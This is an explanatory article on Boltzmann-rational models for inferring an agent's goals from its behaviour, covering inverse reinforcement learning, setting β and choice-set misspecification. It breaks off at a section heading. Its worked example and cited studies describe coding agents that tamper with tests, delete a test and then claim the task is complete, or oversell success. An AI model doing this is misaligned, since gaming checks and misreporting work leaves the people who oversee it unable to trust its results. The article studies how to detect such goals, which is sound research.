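# Boltzmann-rational choice models and the errors they cause in inferring goals from behaviour

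## How a noisy-rational model reads goals from behaviour

When an AI system does something nobody wanted, the people who run it have to work out whether it was pursuing the wrong goal or made a mistake in pursuing the right one. A Boltzmann-rational model is a common tool for telling the two apart. In this model, an agent picks better options more often than worse ones but does not always pick the best, and a single number sets how reliably it picks the better ones. Psychologists and economists use models of this form to predict choices. Researchers use the same model in reverse to infer an agent's goals from its choices.

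The distinction between an error and a wrong goal matters because more skill corrects many errors but makes a wrong goal more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways in which a system can acquire a wrong goal. Its developers or users may give it an imperfect proxy for what they meant. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. The system may also generalise incorrectly from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Someone who saw only the run with the moved coin could easily mistake the agent's behaviour for a clumsy attempt to find it.

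One way to approach the question is to run the system many times and see whether it fails in the same way. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's error into bias, which recurs from run to run, and variance, which changes. They took at least 30 samples per question for most of their tests, on models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, and found that the longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of variance in their errors. This is evidence against a steadily pursued wrong goal in those tasks. But a system can also fail the same way every time without that failure being its goal, and an investigator often has only one incident to examine. Judging how much an incident counts for or against a particular goal requires a model that links goals to choices.

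### The model and its inversion

In what follows the *agent* is the person or AI system under observation, and the *analyst* is whoever tries to infer its goal. A *goal* is a reward or utility function: it says how good each outcome is for the agent. Since most actions matter through what comes after them, the model does not use the immediate reward of an action but its *Q-value*, the total future reward the agent can expect from taking the action in a given situation and acting well afterwards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a recursion:

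Q(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the current situation, a the action, s′ the resulting situation, R the reward and γ a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Using "max" assumes that the agent will choose the best action at every later step.

The analyst also needs a *choice set*, the options the agent is assumed to have chosen from. Sometimes this set is explicit, as when an experimenter shows a person two robot movements and asks which is better, but often it is implicit. Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the example of a person switching a robot off. The act is informative because the person could have done nothing, even though nobody presented those two options. They add that an implicit set is risky because the analyst may get it wrong.

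With these pieces the Boltzmann-rational model is

P(a | s, goal) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every option b in the choice set. The number β is the *inverse temperature*, a name from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a warm system occupies a state of a given energy. (Some papers on the subject, confusingly, call β itself the temperature.) Dividing the probability of one option by that of another removes the sum and leaves exp(β × the difference in their Q-values). At β = 1, an option that is better by one unit is 2.7 times as likely, and one that is better by two units 7.4 times as likely. At β = 0 values make no difference and the agent chooses at random. As β goes to infinity the agent takes only the best option, or splits its choices evenly among the best if several tie.

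Bayes' rule turns the model round:

P(goal | a, s) ∝ P(a | s, goal) × P(goal)

The last factor is the prior, the analyst's probability for the goal before seeing the behaviour. With two candidate goals, it is easier to work in odds and multiply the prior odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observed behaviour is under one goal than under the other. A ratio of 1 means that the behaviour is no evidence about which of the two goals the agent has. Because the ratio only compares goals, an action can be improbable under every goal on the list and still raise the probability of the goal that makes it least improbable.

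### Why an exponential

The oldest argument for the formula comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing one item over another should not depend on what else is on offer. This axiom implies that P(a) = v(a) / Σ v(b), where v is some positive score for each option. To get the exponential, we must also require that adding the same amount to every option's value Q does not change the agent's choice probabilities. The only continuous scores that meet this requirement are of the form exp(βQ), up to a constant factor that cancels. Luce's axiom is a substantive claim about how agents behave, and it is known to fail when the choice set contains near-duplicates.

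Economists derived the same formula from random utility, and Daniel McFadden's 1974 work made it a standard tool for analysing consumer choice. In a random-utility model, the agent always chooses the option with the highest sum of Q and a random term. If the random terms are independent across options and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that arises as the limit for the largest of many random draws) with scale 1/β, then the probability of choosing option a is exactly the Boltzmann formula. The standard deviation of the noise is about 1.28/β, so at β = 1 the noise is as large as a utility gap of 1.28. The noise may be error by the agent, or it may be something the agent cares about that the analyst cannot see and so mistakes for error.

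A third derivation starts from what the analyst knows. Suppose that is only the average value U that the agent achieves. Many probability distributions over the options have that average, and the principle of maximum entropy is to pick the one that builds in the least further information, by maximising H = −Σ p log p. Attach a multiplier β to the condition Σ pQ = U and a multiplier λ to the condition Σ p = 1, and set the derivative with respect to each option's probability to zero:

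−log p(a) − 1 + β Q(a) + λ = 0, so p(a) = exp(β Q(a)) × exp(λ − 1)

The second factor is the same for every option, and the condition that the probabilities add up to 1 fixes it. This leaves the Boltzmann formula, with one β for each average U. Jeon and colleagues interpret this as describing a *satisficing* agent, one that settles for good enough results, with a lower β the further its average U falls below the best option's U. The derivation justifies the formula as a description of the analyst's ignorance, but it doesn't show that a given person or program chooses this way.

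### How the model came into inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) methods infer a reward function from observed behaviour. The early algorithms, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, assumed that the agent behaves optimally. Under that assumption, a single slip is enough to rule out the agent's real goal. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir replaced this assumption with the exponential likelihood on Q-values. They described the likelihood's parameter as the analyst's degree of confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. They also argued that the output should be a probability distribution over goals, because the data seldom single one out. In their example, an agent in a small network of states keeps returning to the same loop, and a high reward at any one of three states would explain this behaviour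 equally well.

Their likelihood for a series of actions is the product of the likelihoods of the single actions. This requires that the agent's way of choosing stays the same over time and that it is not, for example, exploring at random in order to learn. They tested the method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated agents that either had not quite finished learning or looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The estimated rewards were closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. Neither kind of agent was built to choose by the Boltzmann formula, so the test is mild evidence that a method with a wrong model of the agent's errors can still be more accurate than one that assumes no errors.

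A year later, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the exponential to whole paths instead of single actions, so that a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. In the paper's example, three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, and the other two share a road before forking. The action-by-action model assigns 50% to each of the two roads out of A, because they are equally good, so the two routes that share a road get 25% each. The path model assigns each route a third. On the recorded trips of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the path model's best guess shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.3% for the action-by-action model, a small but statistically significant gain.

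Path probabilities of this kind are safe only where actions have certain outcomes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that in a world with chance events they imply an agent that seeks out risk, as if it could pay to be lucky. *Maximum causal entropy*, which Brian Ziebart developed next, repairs this. It models an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The resulting policy looks just like the Boltzmann formula, but with a "soft" Q-value in which

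(1/β) · log Σ exp(β Q(s′, a′)) replaces max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses noisily at the current step, but its action values are calculated as if it will choose perfectly afterwards. A maximum-causal-entropy agent chooses noisily at every step, and its action values account for the later noise. In the route example, the shared road's soft value is higher by log 2 (at β = 1) because it leads to two good routes. This doubles the odds of taking that road, so each of the three routes again has probability one third.

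The two models can predict opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate imagine a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with connections to miss. As an illustration with β = 1 and no discounting, the connecting route could be worth 3 if the traveller watches the clock at the station and 0 otherwise, and the direct train 2.5 whether the traveller reads or sleeps. The ordinary Q-values are then 3 and 2.5, so a Boltzmann-rational traveller takes the connection 62% of the time. The soft values are log(e³ + 1) = 3.05 and log(2e^2.5) = 3.19, so a more cautious traveller who chooses by soft values takes it 46% of the time. An analyst who applies the Boltzmann formula to this second traveller will see more direct trips than the formula predicts and conclude that the traveller likes direct trains for their own sake. The models coincide for a single decision with nothing to choose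 afterwards.

### A coding agent edits a test

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software on a user's behalf. Developers commonly check its work with tests, small programs that fail if the code does not do what it should. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions. In one, the agent had to convert a set of tests, could not get one of them to work, deleted it and announced that the conversion was complete. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this "test-oracle tampering", a term that covers any change to the tests or expected outputs that decide whether code counts as correct. Of three commercial coding agents in *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for ways of gaming a task, only Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted or modified the test file.

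The running example is a simplified version of the situation, in which a coding agent must make failing tests pass and has three options: fix the bug (A), edit the test so that it passes (B), or stop and report failure (C). The analyst considers two goals. Under the intended goal, working software, a fix is worth 2, an honest report 1 and an edited test 0. Under the proxy goal, "tests show green", a fix and an edited test are each worth 2 because both turn the tests green, and a report is worth 0. These utilities are the Q-values, and β is 1.

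| Option | Utility, intended goal | Probability | Utility, proxy goal | Probability | Likelihood ratio, proxy to intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fix the bug | 2 | 0.665 | 2 | 0.468 | 0.70 |
| B: edit the test | 0 | 0.090 | 2 | 0.468 | 5.2 |
| C: stop and report | 1 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.26 |

The agent edits the test. This has probability 1 / (e² + e + 1) = 0.090 under the intended goal and e² / (2e² + 1) = 0.468 under the proxy goal, so the likelihood ratio is 5.2 in favour of the proxy goal. If the analyst began with a 5% probability that the agent has the proxy goal, the prior odds were 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying by 5.2 gives posterior odds of 0.274, or a probability of about 21%.

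So the incident makes the proxy goal four times as probable, but it is still more likely that an agent with the intended goal made a mistake. A fix would have lowered the probability of the proxy goal from 5% to only 3.6%, because both goals favour fixing, while an honest report would have lowered it to 1.3%. If the agent edits the test in a second session, the probability rises to 59%, and after a third it is 88%, provided that the sessions are independent draws from the same model. Three edits with a common cause, such as an ambiguous line in the instructions, provide little more evidence than one.

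Each input to this calculation is open to dispute. Scoring test edits at zero assumes that the test is right, but the experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) include a faulty test that honest agents' code fails. The 5% is also an assumption. Zhang's figures cannot supply it directly because they count behaviour, not goals, and it should differ between systems. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reported on 6 December that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Setting β = 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but it describes a rather poor worker, which averages 1.58 out of 2 under the intended goal and edits the test in one session out of eleven with no reason to. Zhang found severe cases of overselling success in 1.8% of sessions in a public collection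 and 0.1% of sessions from Transluce, Zhang's own organisation. Those rates are not strictly comparable with the example's, but they suggest that the example assumes too much noise, which matters because the strength of the evidence depends heavily on β.

### When the model is wrong

*Misspecification* is a difference between the analyst's model of behaviour and the process that produced it. (The safety report's term "goal misspecification" refers to a different problem, a developer's mistake in stating a goal.) Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever write down a behaviour model free of misspecification, because it would need a full account of how preferences lead to actions, which would settle much of psychology. In a companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to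 very large errors in the inferred reward.

The resulting errors take two forms. One is a *spurious goal*, which the analysis attributes to an agent that does not have it. Suppose the coding agent has the intended goal, but training has also given it a habit of editing the test in half of its sessions, whatever the consequences. Over ten sessions it fixes five bugs and edits five tests. The analyst's model does not include habits, so it can treat an edit only as random noise or as the pursuit of a goal, and noise is unlikely to produce five edits. The likelihood ratios multiply to about 660, which raises the probability of the proxy goal from 5% to 97%. More sessions of the same kind would raise it further.

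A *hidden goal* is one that the agent has but the analysis misses or treats as noise. The simplest way to miss a goal is to leave it off the list of candidates, so that every edited test is read as the one-in-eleven slip. A goal can also be missed when it is on the list. Suppose the agent wants only green tests but always fixes the bug when the fix is easy. Under the Boltzmann formula, an agent with this proxy goal is indifferent between fixing and editing, so it should edit about as often as it fixes. After ten clean fixes on ten easy bugs, the probability of the proxy goal falls from 5% to 0.16%, even though it is the agent's actual goal and the agent may edit the test when the next bug is hard to fix.

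## Setting the inverse temperature

Analysts need a value of β before they can use the Boltzmann formula to treat an incident as evidence about goals, and many use a default. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the usual model of human comparisons leaves β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the noise level as known and calls this a common convention. Whether a default is harmless or determines the result depends on what else the analyst has already fixed.

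### β and the size of the reward

Multiplying every reward by a positive number k also multiplies every Q-value by k, because the recursion that defines Q-values only adds, averages and takes maxima. The Boltzmann formula contains Q only in the product βQ, so dividing β by k restores the original choice probabilities. For example, an agent with β = 1 and utilities of 2, 1 and 0 behaves the same as an agent with β = 2 and utilities of 1, ½ and 0, and no number of observations can distinguish them.

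Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, compare this to being unable to tell a very rational player in a low-stakes game from a very irrational one in a high-stakes game. They study two-player games in which each player responds noisily to the other. Their method first estimates the reward divided by the temperature (that is, multiplied by β), then separates reward from temperature by assuming a length for the vector of reward weights. If the assumed length is wrong, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the weights are unchanged. In simulated games with 20 actions per player, they misstated the length by factors from 0.1 to 10, and the error in the weights' direction stayed low.

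In the coding-agent example, the analyst's utilities fix the scale, so any value of β is a factual claim about how often an honest agent makes mistakes.

### The coding agent at other values of β

At β = 3, an agent with the intended goal edits the test with probability 1 / (e⁶ + e³ + 1) = 0.0024, and an agent with the proxy goal does so with probability e⁶ / (2e⁶ + 1) = 0.499. The likelihood ratio is about 212. Prior odds of 0.053 become posterior odds of 11.2, so one edited test now raises the probability of the proxy goal from 5% to 92%.

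| β | Probability of an edit, intended goal | Probability of an edit, proxy goal | Likelihood ratio | Probability of proxy goal after one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.186 | 0.422 | 2.3 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.468 | 5.2 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.495 | 31 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.0024 | 0.499 | 212 | 92% |

The incident is the same in every row. At β = 0, an edit is equally likely under both goals, so it isn't evidence for either. As β rises, the ratio changes almost entirely because an edit is the worst option under the intended goal, and its probability under that goal soon falls close to zero. When β is large, each unit increase multiplies the ratio by about e², or 7.4.

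Real data are compatible with a wide range of the β values in this table. If an honest agent edited tests at Zhang's two rates of severe overselling, 1.8% and 0.1% of sessions, β would be about 1.9 or 3.4, and the proxy goal would have a probability of 59% or 96%. Zhang's rates also include any sessions in which the agent did have a wrong goal.

The exponential also makes the strong assumption that slips become exponentially rarer as they get worse. The survey describes an alternative from Paul Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on human feedback, in which people follow the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and otherwise choose completely at random. Applied to the coding agent at β = 3, this raises the chance of an honest edit from 0.24% to 3.5% and cuts the likelihood ratio from 212 to 13.6, which gives a posterior of 42%. The ratio never exceeds 14.5, however high β is. This version is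 better for an analyst who is confident that an agent is usually reliable, but not that its worst slips are exponentially rare.

### Overestimating β does more harm

Suppose the analyst assumes β = 3 for a group of honest agents whose real β is 1. One in eleven of them will edit the test by mistake in a given session, and that single edit will make the analyst 92% confident that the agent has the proxy goal. Assuming too low a β can instead hide a real proxy goal for a long time. At an assumed β of 0.1, an edit has a likelihood ratio of only 1.18, so it takes 18 edits in a row to raise the probability of the proxy goal from 5% to above 50%, compared with two at β = 1.

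Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much the choice of β matters. Their simulated people moved across a 10 × 10 grid of tiles in four colours. The goal was a vector of four rewards, one per colour, with its length set to 1 to fix the scale. The simulated people gave feedback by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, or stopping a robot partway along a route. To fit β, the researchers collected five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward vectors. They then inferred an unknown vector from five more pieces, using the fitted β, the true β or a default of 1. They measured regret, the share of the achievable true reward that an agent loses by acting on the inferred reward.

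The default did far worse than the fitted value when the simulated person was much noisier than β = 1, while the fitted value performed about as well as the true one. When the person was less noisy than that, the default reduced performance only slightly, but it gave less accurate estimates of the four numbers themselves. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to differences that leave the best behaviour unchanged, such as a constant added to every reward. Underestimating β is therefore less safe for an analyst who wants to know the goal, and not just to act well on it.

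They also give a mathematical explanation. If the agent picks an option that is worse than the best by g, the probability of that choice under its real goal is at most exp(−βg), so the real goal loses support exponentially as the assumed β rises. A higher β also concentrates the posterior on fewer goals, which makes the analyst more confident in the mistaken inference.

Their further claim, that an optimal agent's true goal fits its behaviour best at any assumed β, is too strong. The proof leaves out the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the coding example is a counterexample. An agent with the proxy goal chooses optimally when it fixes the bug, but that choice is more probable under the intended goal than under the proxy goal, by a factor of 1.4 at β = 1 and 1.9 at β = 3. Underestimating β is usually safer than overestimating it, but it does not guarantee that the true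 goal will fit best.

### When a fitted β absorbs a bias

Ghosal and colleagues then gave their simulated people biases unknown to the analyst. Some were myopic and discounted the future too heavily. Some had an "extremal" bias, giving too much weight to the most intense moments of an experience. Others were optimists or pessimists, who misjudged the chances of good and bad outcomes. Fitting β reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias but not for optimism. For people with both myopia and extremal bias, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases.

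This depends partly on whether a β fitted to known rewards also suits unknown ones. The best-fitting β was nearly the same for every reward under myopia, but it varied under optimism, so a value that suited the calibration tasks could be wrong for the real one. Even with a stable β and a close match to the behaviour, the rewards inferred under extreme myopia were worse than those from the exact model, because almost every candidate reward fitted equally well.

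Letting β absorb a bias can leave the analyst unable to detect a change in the agent's goal. The coding agent with a habit edits the test in half of its sessions and fixes the bug in the rest. Suppose the analyst calibrates β on tasks where the agent is known to have the intended goal. The agent averages 1 out of 2 on these tasks, the same as random choice among the three options would earn, so the best-fitting β is 0. A fitted β near zero therefore doesn't prove that an agent has no goal. With β at 0, the probability of the proxy goal stays at 5% after five edits in ten sessions, instead of rising to 97%. But it would also stay at 5% after any other behaviour, so the analyst would never detect the proxy goal if later training did give it to the agent.

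Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study with seven people. The participants steered through the grid with arrow keys at six steps per second, using deliberately slippery controls, and compared pairs of routes with no time limit. For each of five rewards, the researchers fitted β on the other four. The fitted β gave better results than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the advantage was clearest when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The difference was not significant for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. Seven people are too few to say how large the benefit would be elsewhere, but the study illustrates that β depends on the task as well as the person. A coding agent's β on easy bugs may therefore be a poor estimate of its β on hard ones.

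*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models a human demonstrator with a separate β for each feature of the task. It uses a different set of β values after the robot directs the demonstrator's attention to features that earlier demonstrations neglected.

### A separate β for every comparison

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback: people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose lowering β for the comparisons that a cognitive bias has probably distorted. Another language model serves as a judge and estimates the probability D that the preferred answer reflects a bias. The comparison then gets

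β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. A comparison that looks sound has a β near 1, and a suspect one has a β near 0 and hardly affects the reward model.

The researchers tested this on simulated feedback in which three out of four labels favoured the biased answer. On about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases, the model trained with a varying β gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training. Models trained with a fixed β, from 0.1 to 1, scored about 1.7%.

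Because of the scale ambiguity, no fixed β could have worked. If three labels out of four prefer the biased answer, the best-fitting reward gap in its favour is log(3)/β, which is 1.1 at β = 1 and 11 at β = 0.1. Changing β changes the size of the gap but never its direction. If β varies between labels, the correct answer comes out ahead once the labels in its favour have more than three times the β of the labels against it.

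The method therefore depends on how well the judge detects each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, the rate of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β baseline. For the four where the judge was close to guessing, it rose by at most one point. The researchers also used examples with known answers to choose θ and k, and to reverse the judge's scores for biases it consistently got wrong. Their results are good evidence that β can offset a bias that someone already knows how to recognise, but they offer little help with an unknown bias.

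### When a wrong β only rescales the reward

The results of two other papers from 2026 seem to conflict on how much a wrong β matters. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) present a method that infers a probability distribution over rewards. In their main experiments, they gave it the β that had generated the demonstrations. In an appendix, they tested every combination of true and assumed β from a set of four values, ranging from random to optimal behaviour, with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds for each test. They measured how much probability the learner gave to the best action in situations it had not seen. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a β below the true one. Overall, a slight underestimate was better than an overestimate, and the choice of β still mattered with more data.

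Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that a wrong β "simply amounts to a rescaled reward". To an analyst who assumes β, an expert who acts with inverse temperature β_E looks like one with inverse temperature β and rewards β_E/β times as large. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues show that for small mismatches the expert's resulting shortfall is at most (β_E/β − 1)² times a constant that depends on the reward and the environments. That is at most 0.01 of the constant for a 10% mismatch and 0.04 for a 20% mismatch. More demonstrations do not remove the shortfall. It arises only because their analysis measures behaviour by reward plus a bonus for randomness, and rescaling the reward changes the balance between the two. An agent that maximised reward alone would act the same on the rescaled reward as on the original.

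The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the data and the reward's scale. A wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred reward if the analyst has unlimited data and lets the reward take any size. Even Villin and colleagues' result requires the rescaled reward to stay within their method's limit on reward size. Bajgar and colleagues had at most 15 demonstrations and a prior that favoured rewards of a certain size, so the inferred reward could not scale freely to compensate for a wrong β.

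Suppose the coding agent has the intended goal and a real β of 1, but the analyst assumes 3. With data from unlimited sessions and no utilities fixed in advance, the analyst will infer values of 0.67 for a fix, 0.33 for a report and 0 for an edit. The order and proportions are right, but the scale is wrong. Values of 2, 1.67 and 1.33 fit equally well, because adding a constant to all three doesn't change the choice probabilities. An analyst who took those numbers at face value would conclude that the agent considers a faked test two-thirds as good as a real fix, a spurious goal produced entirely by the wrong β.

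If the analyst instead keeps the two goals with their original utilities, small samples can mislead, and one unlucky session puts the probability of the proxy goal at 92%. Over many sessions, the fixes and honest reports outweigh the edits, and the odds of the proxy goal are multiplied by about 0.43 per session on average. More data help here only because the agent's errors are Boltzmann noise and not a habit.

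### Choosing a value

The most direct way to set β is to calibrate it on tasks where the analyst knows the agent's goal. For single decisions, the best-fitting β is the one at which the model's average value equals the average the agent achieved. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) proves that average reward never falls as β rises, even over many steps, so a higher observed average never implies a lower β. Suppose the coding agent is known to have the intended goal in 100 calibration tasks, where it fixes 91 bugs, reports failure eight times and edits one test. Its average is 1.90, which gives a β of about 2.4 and raises the probability of the proxy goal after a later test edit to 77%. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval for β is still roughly 1.8 to 3.0, and the probability ranges from 53% to 92% across that interval.

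Calibrating the inverse temperature requires knowing the agent's goal. Ghosal and colleagues could tell their participants what to aim for, but they acknowledge that this will not always be possible. Telling an AI system what to aim for does not establish that it has adopted that goal, which is the question at issue. A partial solution is to calibrate on tasks where all the candidate goals rank the options in the same order, such as fixing bugs in a project whose tests the agent cannot edit. Giving up on a bug it could have fixed is then an error under every candidate goal. The tasks should also be about as hard as the one in which the incident occurred.

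When calibration is impossible or leaves a wide interval, the analyst can put a prior on β, but must average each goal's likelihood over that prior before taking the ratio. If β is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the probability of an edit is 0.046 under the intended goal and 0.484 under the proxy goal, so the ratio is 10.5 and the posterior is 36%. This is well below the midpoint between 21% and 92%, because an agent with the intended goal is more likely to make an edit when β is low. The prior on β is meaningful only if the utilities have a fixed scale. The analyst can instead fit β separately for each goal, as the maximum entropy goal-directedness score does. This removes the dependence on scale but weakens the evidence from a single act. For one edit, the best fit is β = 0 under the intended goal and infinite β under the proxy goal, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

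However β is chosen, the analyst should report results over a range of values. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, did this for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigating a small maze. They inferred how much the model valued each position and measured how much value its actions gave up, given what it appeared to believe about its position. At β = 1, the average loss was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Changing β changed the scale of the inferred values, and therefore the size of these losses. The loss was lower after reasoning at every β tested, so the direction of the change is a finding about the model.

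For the coding agent, with a 5% prior on the proxy goal, one edit to the test makes that goal more likely than not if β is above about 1.7. At that value, an agent with the intended goal edits the test in 2.6% of sessions. The analyst can therefore ask whether coding agents with the intended goal edit tests more or less often than that, which is easier to answer than what β is.

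## Listing the options the agent could have chosen

The calculations so far have assumed that the coding agent could have fixed the bug. If it could not, it was choosing from a different set of options when it edited the test, even though its action was the same. The denominator of the Boltzmann formula includes every option in the choice set, so each option that the analyst lists and the agent didn't take counts as evidence about the agent's goal.

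*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop stocks an expensive, flashy pack and a cheaper, dull-looking pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

Suppose β is 1 and the pack that better suits the shopper's goal is worth one unit more than the other. The robot then calculates that the purchase is 2.7 times as probable if the shopper likes flashy packaging as if the shopper wants cheap peanuts. After ten such trips the ratio is about 22,000. But the shopper's real choice set contained only one pack, so buying it had probability 1 under every goal, and the correct ratio is 1 after any number of trips. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented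 Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) makes the same point about a person who eats at the only restaurant in a small town.

### A bug the agent cannot fix

The effect of the choice set is easier to see if we split the likelihood ratio for an edited test into two factors:

ratio = exp(β × [edit's value under proxy goal − edit's value under intended goal]) × Z(intended) / Z(proxy)

Here Z is the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula for each goal. At β = 1 the first factor is e², or 7.4, and depends only on what the agent did. The unchosen options affect the ratio through the Z values, which are 11.1 and 15.8 when all three options are listed. These values reduce the ratio from 7.4 to 5.2.

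If the agent cannot fix the bug, option A drops out and the Zs fall to 3.7 and 8.4. The ratio is then 3.3, and one edited test raises the probability of the proxy goal from 5% to 15% instead of 21%. At β = 3 the ratio falls from 212 to 21, and the probability from 92% to 53%. The best alternative left to an agent with the intended goal is an honest report, which is only one unit better than an edit, so a slip is more likely. An analyst who leaves the fix on the list mistakes some of the agent's inability for preference. (Whether an agent could have fixed a given bug is a question of measuring its abilities, which the next section takes up.)

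In general, if choosing an option is evidence against a goal, rejecting it is evidence for that goal, and vice versa. Choosing a fix would have been mild evidence against the proxy goal, with a ratio of 0.70, so the agent's apparent rejection of a fix is mild evidence for it.

### Five ways to get the choice set wrong

An analyst who sees the agent do something not on the list knows that the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues studied the cases without this warning, where the agent's choice is on the list but other entries are wrong. They sorted these cases into five classes, by how the assumed choice set differs from the real one and by whether the agent really had the best option, meaning the one in either set that best serves its true goal.

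| Class | Error in the assumed choice set | Did the agent have the best option? | Usual effect on the analyst's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out real options | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds unavailable options | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | Too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds unavailable options | No | Too low | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | No | No clear direction | 2.059 |

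There is no class B1, because a list that only leaves things out cannot contain a best option that the agent lacked.

The experiments used four 20 × 20 grids with lava on some squares and a goal in one corner. The reward depended on lava, reaching the goal and the number of steps, and the analyst had to infer the weights for lava and steps. Freedman and colleagues generated six random pairs of real and assumed choice sets per grid for each class, which made 24 pairs per class. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in the real set, and the analyst applied the Boltzmann formula to the assumed set.

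They compared the result with what the analyst would have inferred from the real set of options. They measured the effect on confidence by the change in entropy, which is a measure of how spread out the analyst's probabilities are. The change averaged 0.256 towards overconfidence in A1 and the same amount towards underconfidence in A2. They measured regret against acting on the correct inference, not against the best achievable reward, so regret is negative when the mistake happens to help.

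Median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set often did not change what the robot would do. The high mean in B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret, one of which, at 24.7, accounts for half the class total. With 24 cases and a standard deviation of 6.4, the mean has a standard error of about 1.3, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much worse B3 is than B2.

The explanation for B3 is more convincing than the average. In A3 the agent picks the best option of all, so nothing on the analyst's list can beat it. In B2 the list includes every option the agent turned down, so at least some entries are worse than its choice. B3 has neither safeguard, so the agent may have picked the least bad of several poor options, while the analyst's list leaves out the worse ones and includes better ones the agent never had. The agent's choice is then the worst on the list for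 its true goal, and the analyst infers the opposite goal. In one of the grids, a simulated person who wanted short paths and little lava appeared to want long paths and a lot of lava.

The same thing can happen with the coding agent. Suppose it cannot fix the bug, its software gives it no way to stop and report, and it can only edit one test or delete the whole test file. Deletion is worth −2 under the intended goal and 2 under the proxy goal, since no test is left to fail. At β = 1, the agent edits the test with probability 0.88 under the intended goal and 0.5 under the proxy goal. The ratio of the proxy probability to the intended one is 0.57, so the edit is evidence for the intended goal. An analyst who assumes the original three options gets a ratio of 5.2, or 212 at β = 3, and takes the edit as evidence for the proxy goal.

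Freedman and colleagues also proved that the errors in A1 and A2 cancel out on average if each pair of real and assumed sets is as likely as its reverse. Swapping the two sets turns a case of A1 into a case of A2. If the person would make the same choice from either set, the swap also reverses the sign of the regret, so every harmful case has a helpful counterpart. The theorem doesn't apply to an analyst who always errs in the same direction.

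Real biases tend to run in one direction. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean "end". The robot also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. That path was better by the person's own reward, but the person hadn't considered it and demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot took this as a rejection of the safer path, and this one extra option was enough to make it infer a badly wrong goal, with a regret of 0.666.

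### A long list or a short one

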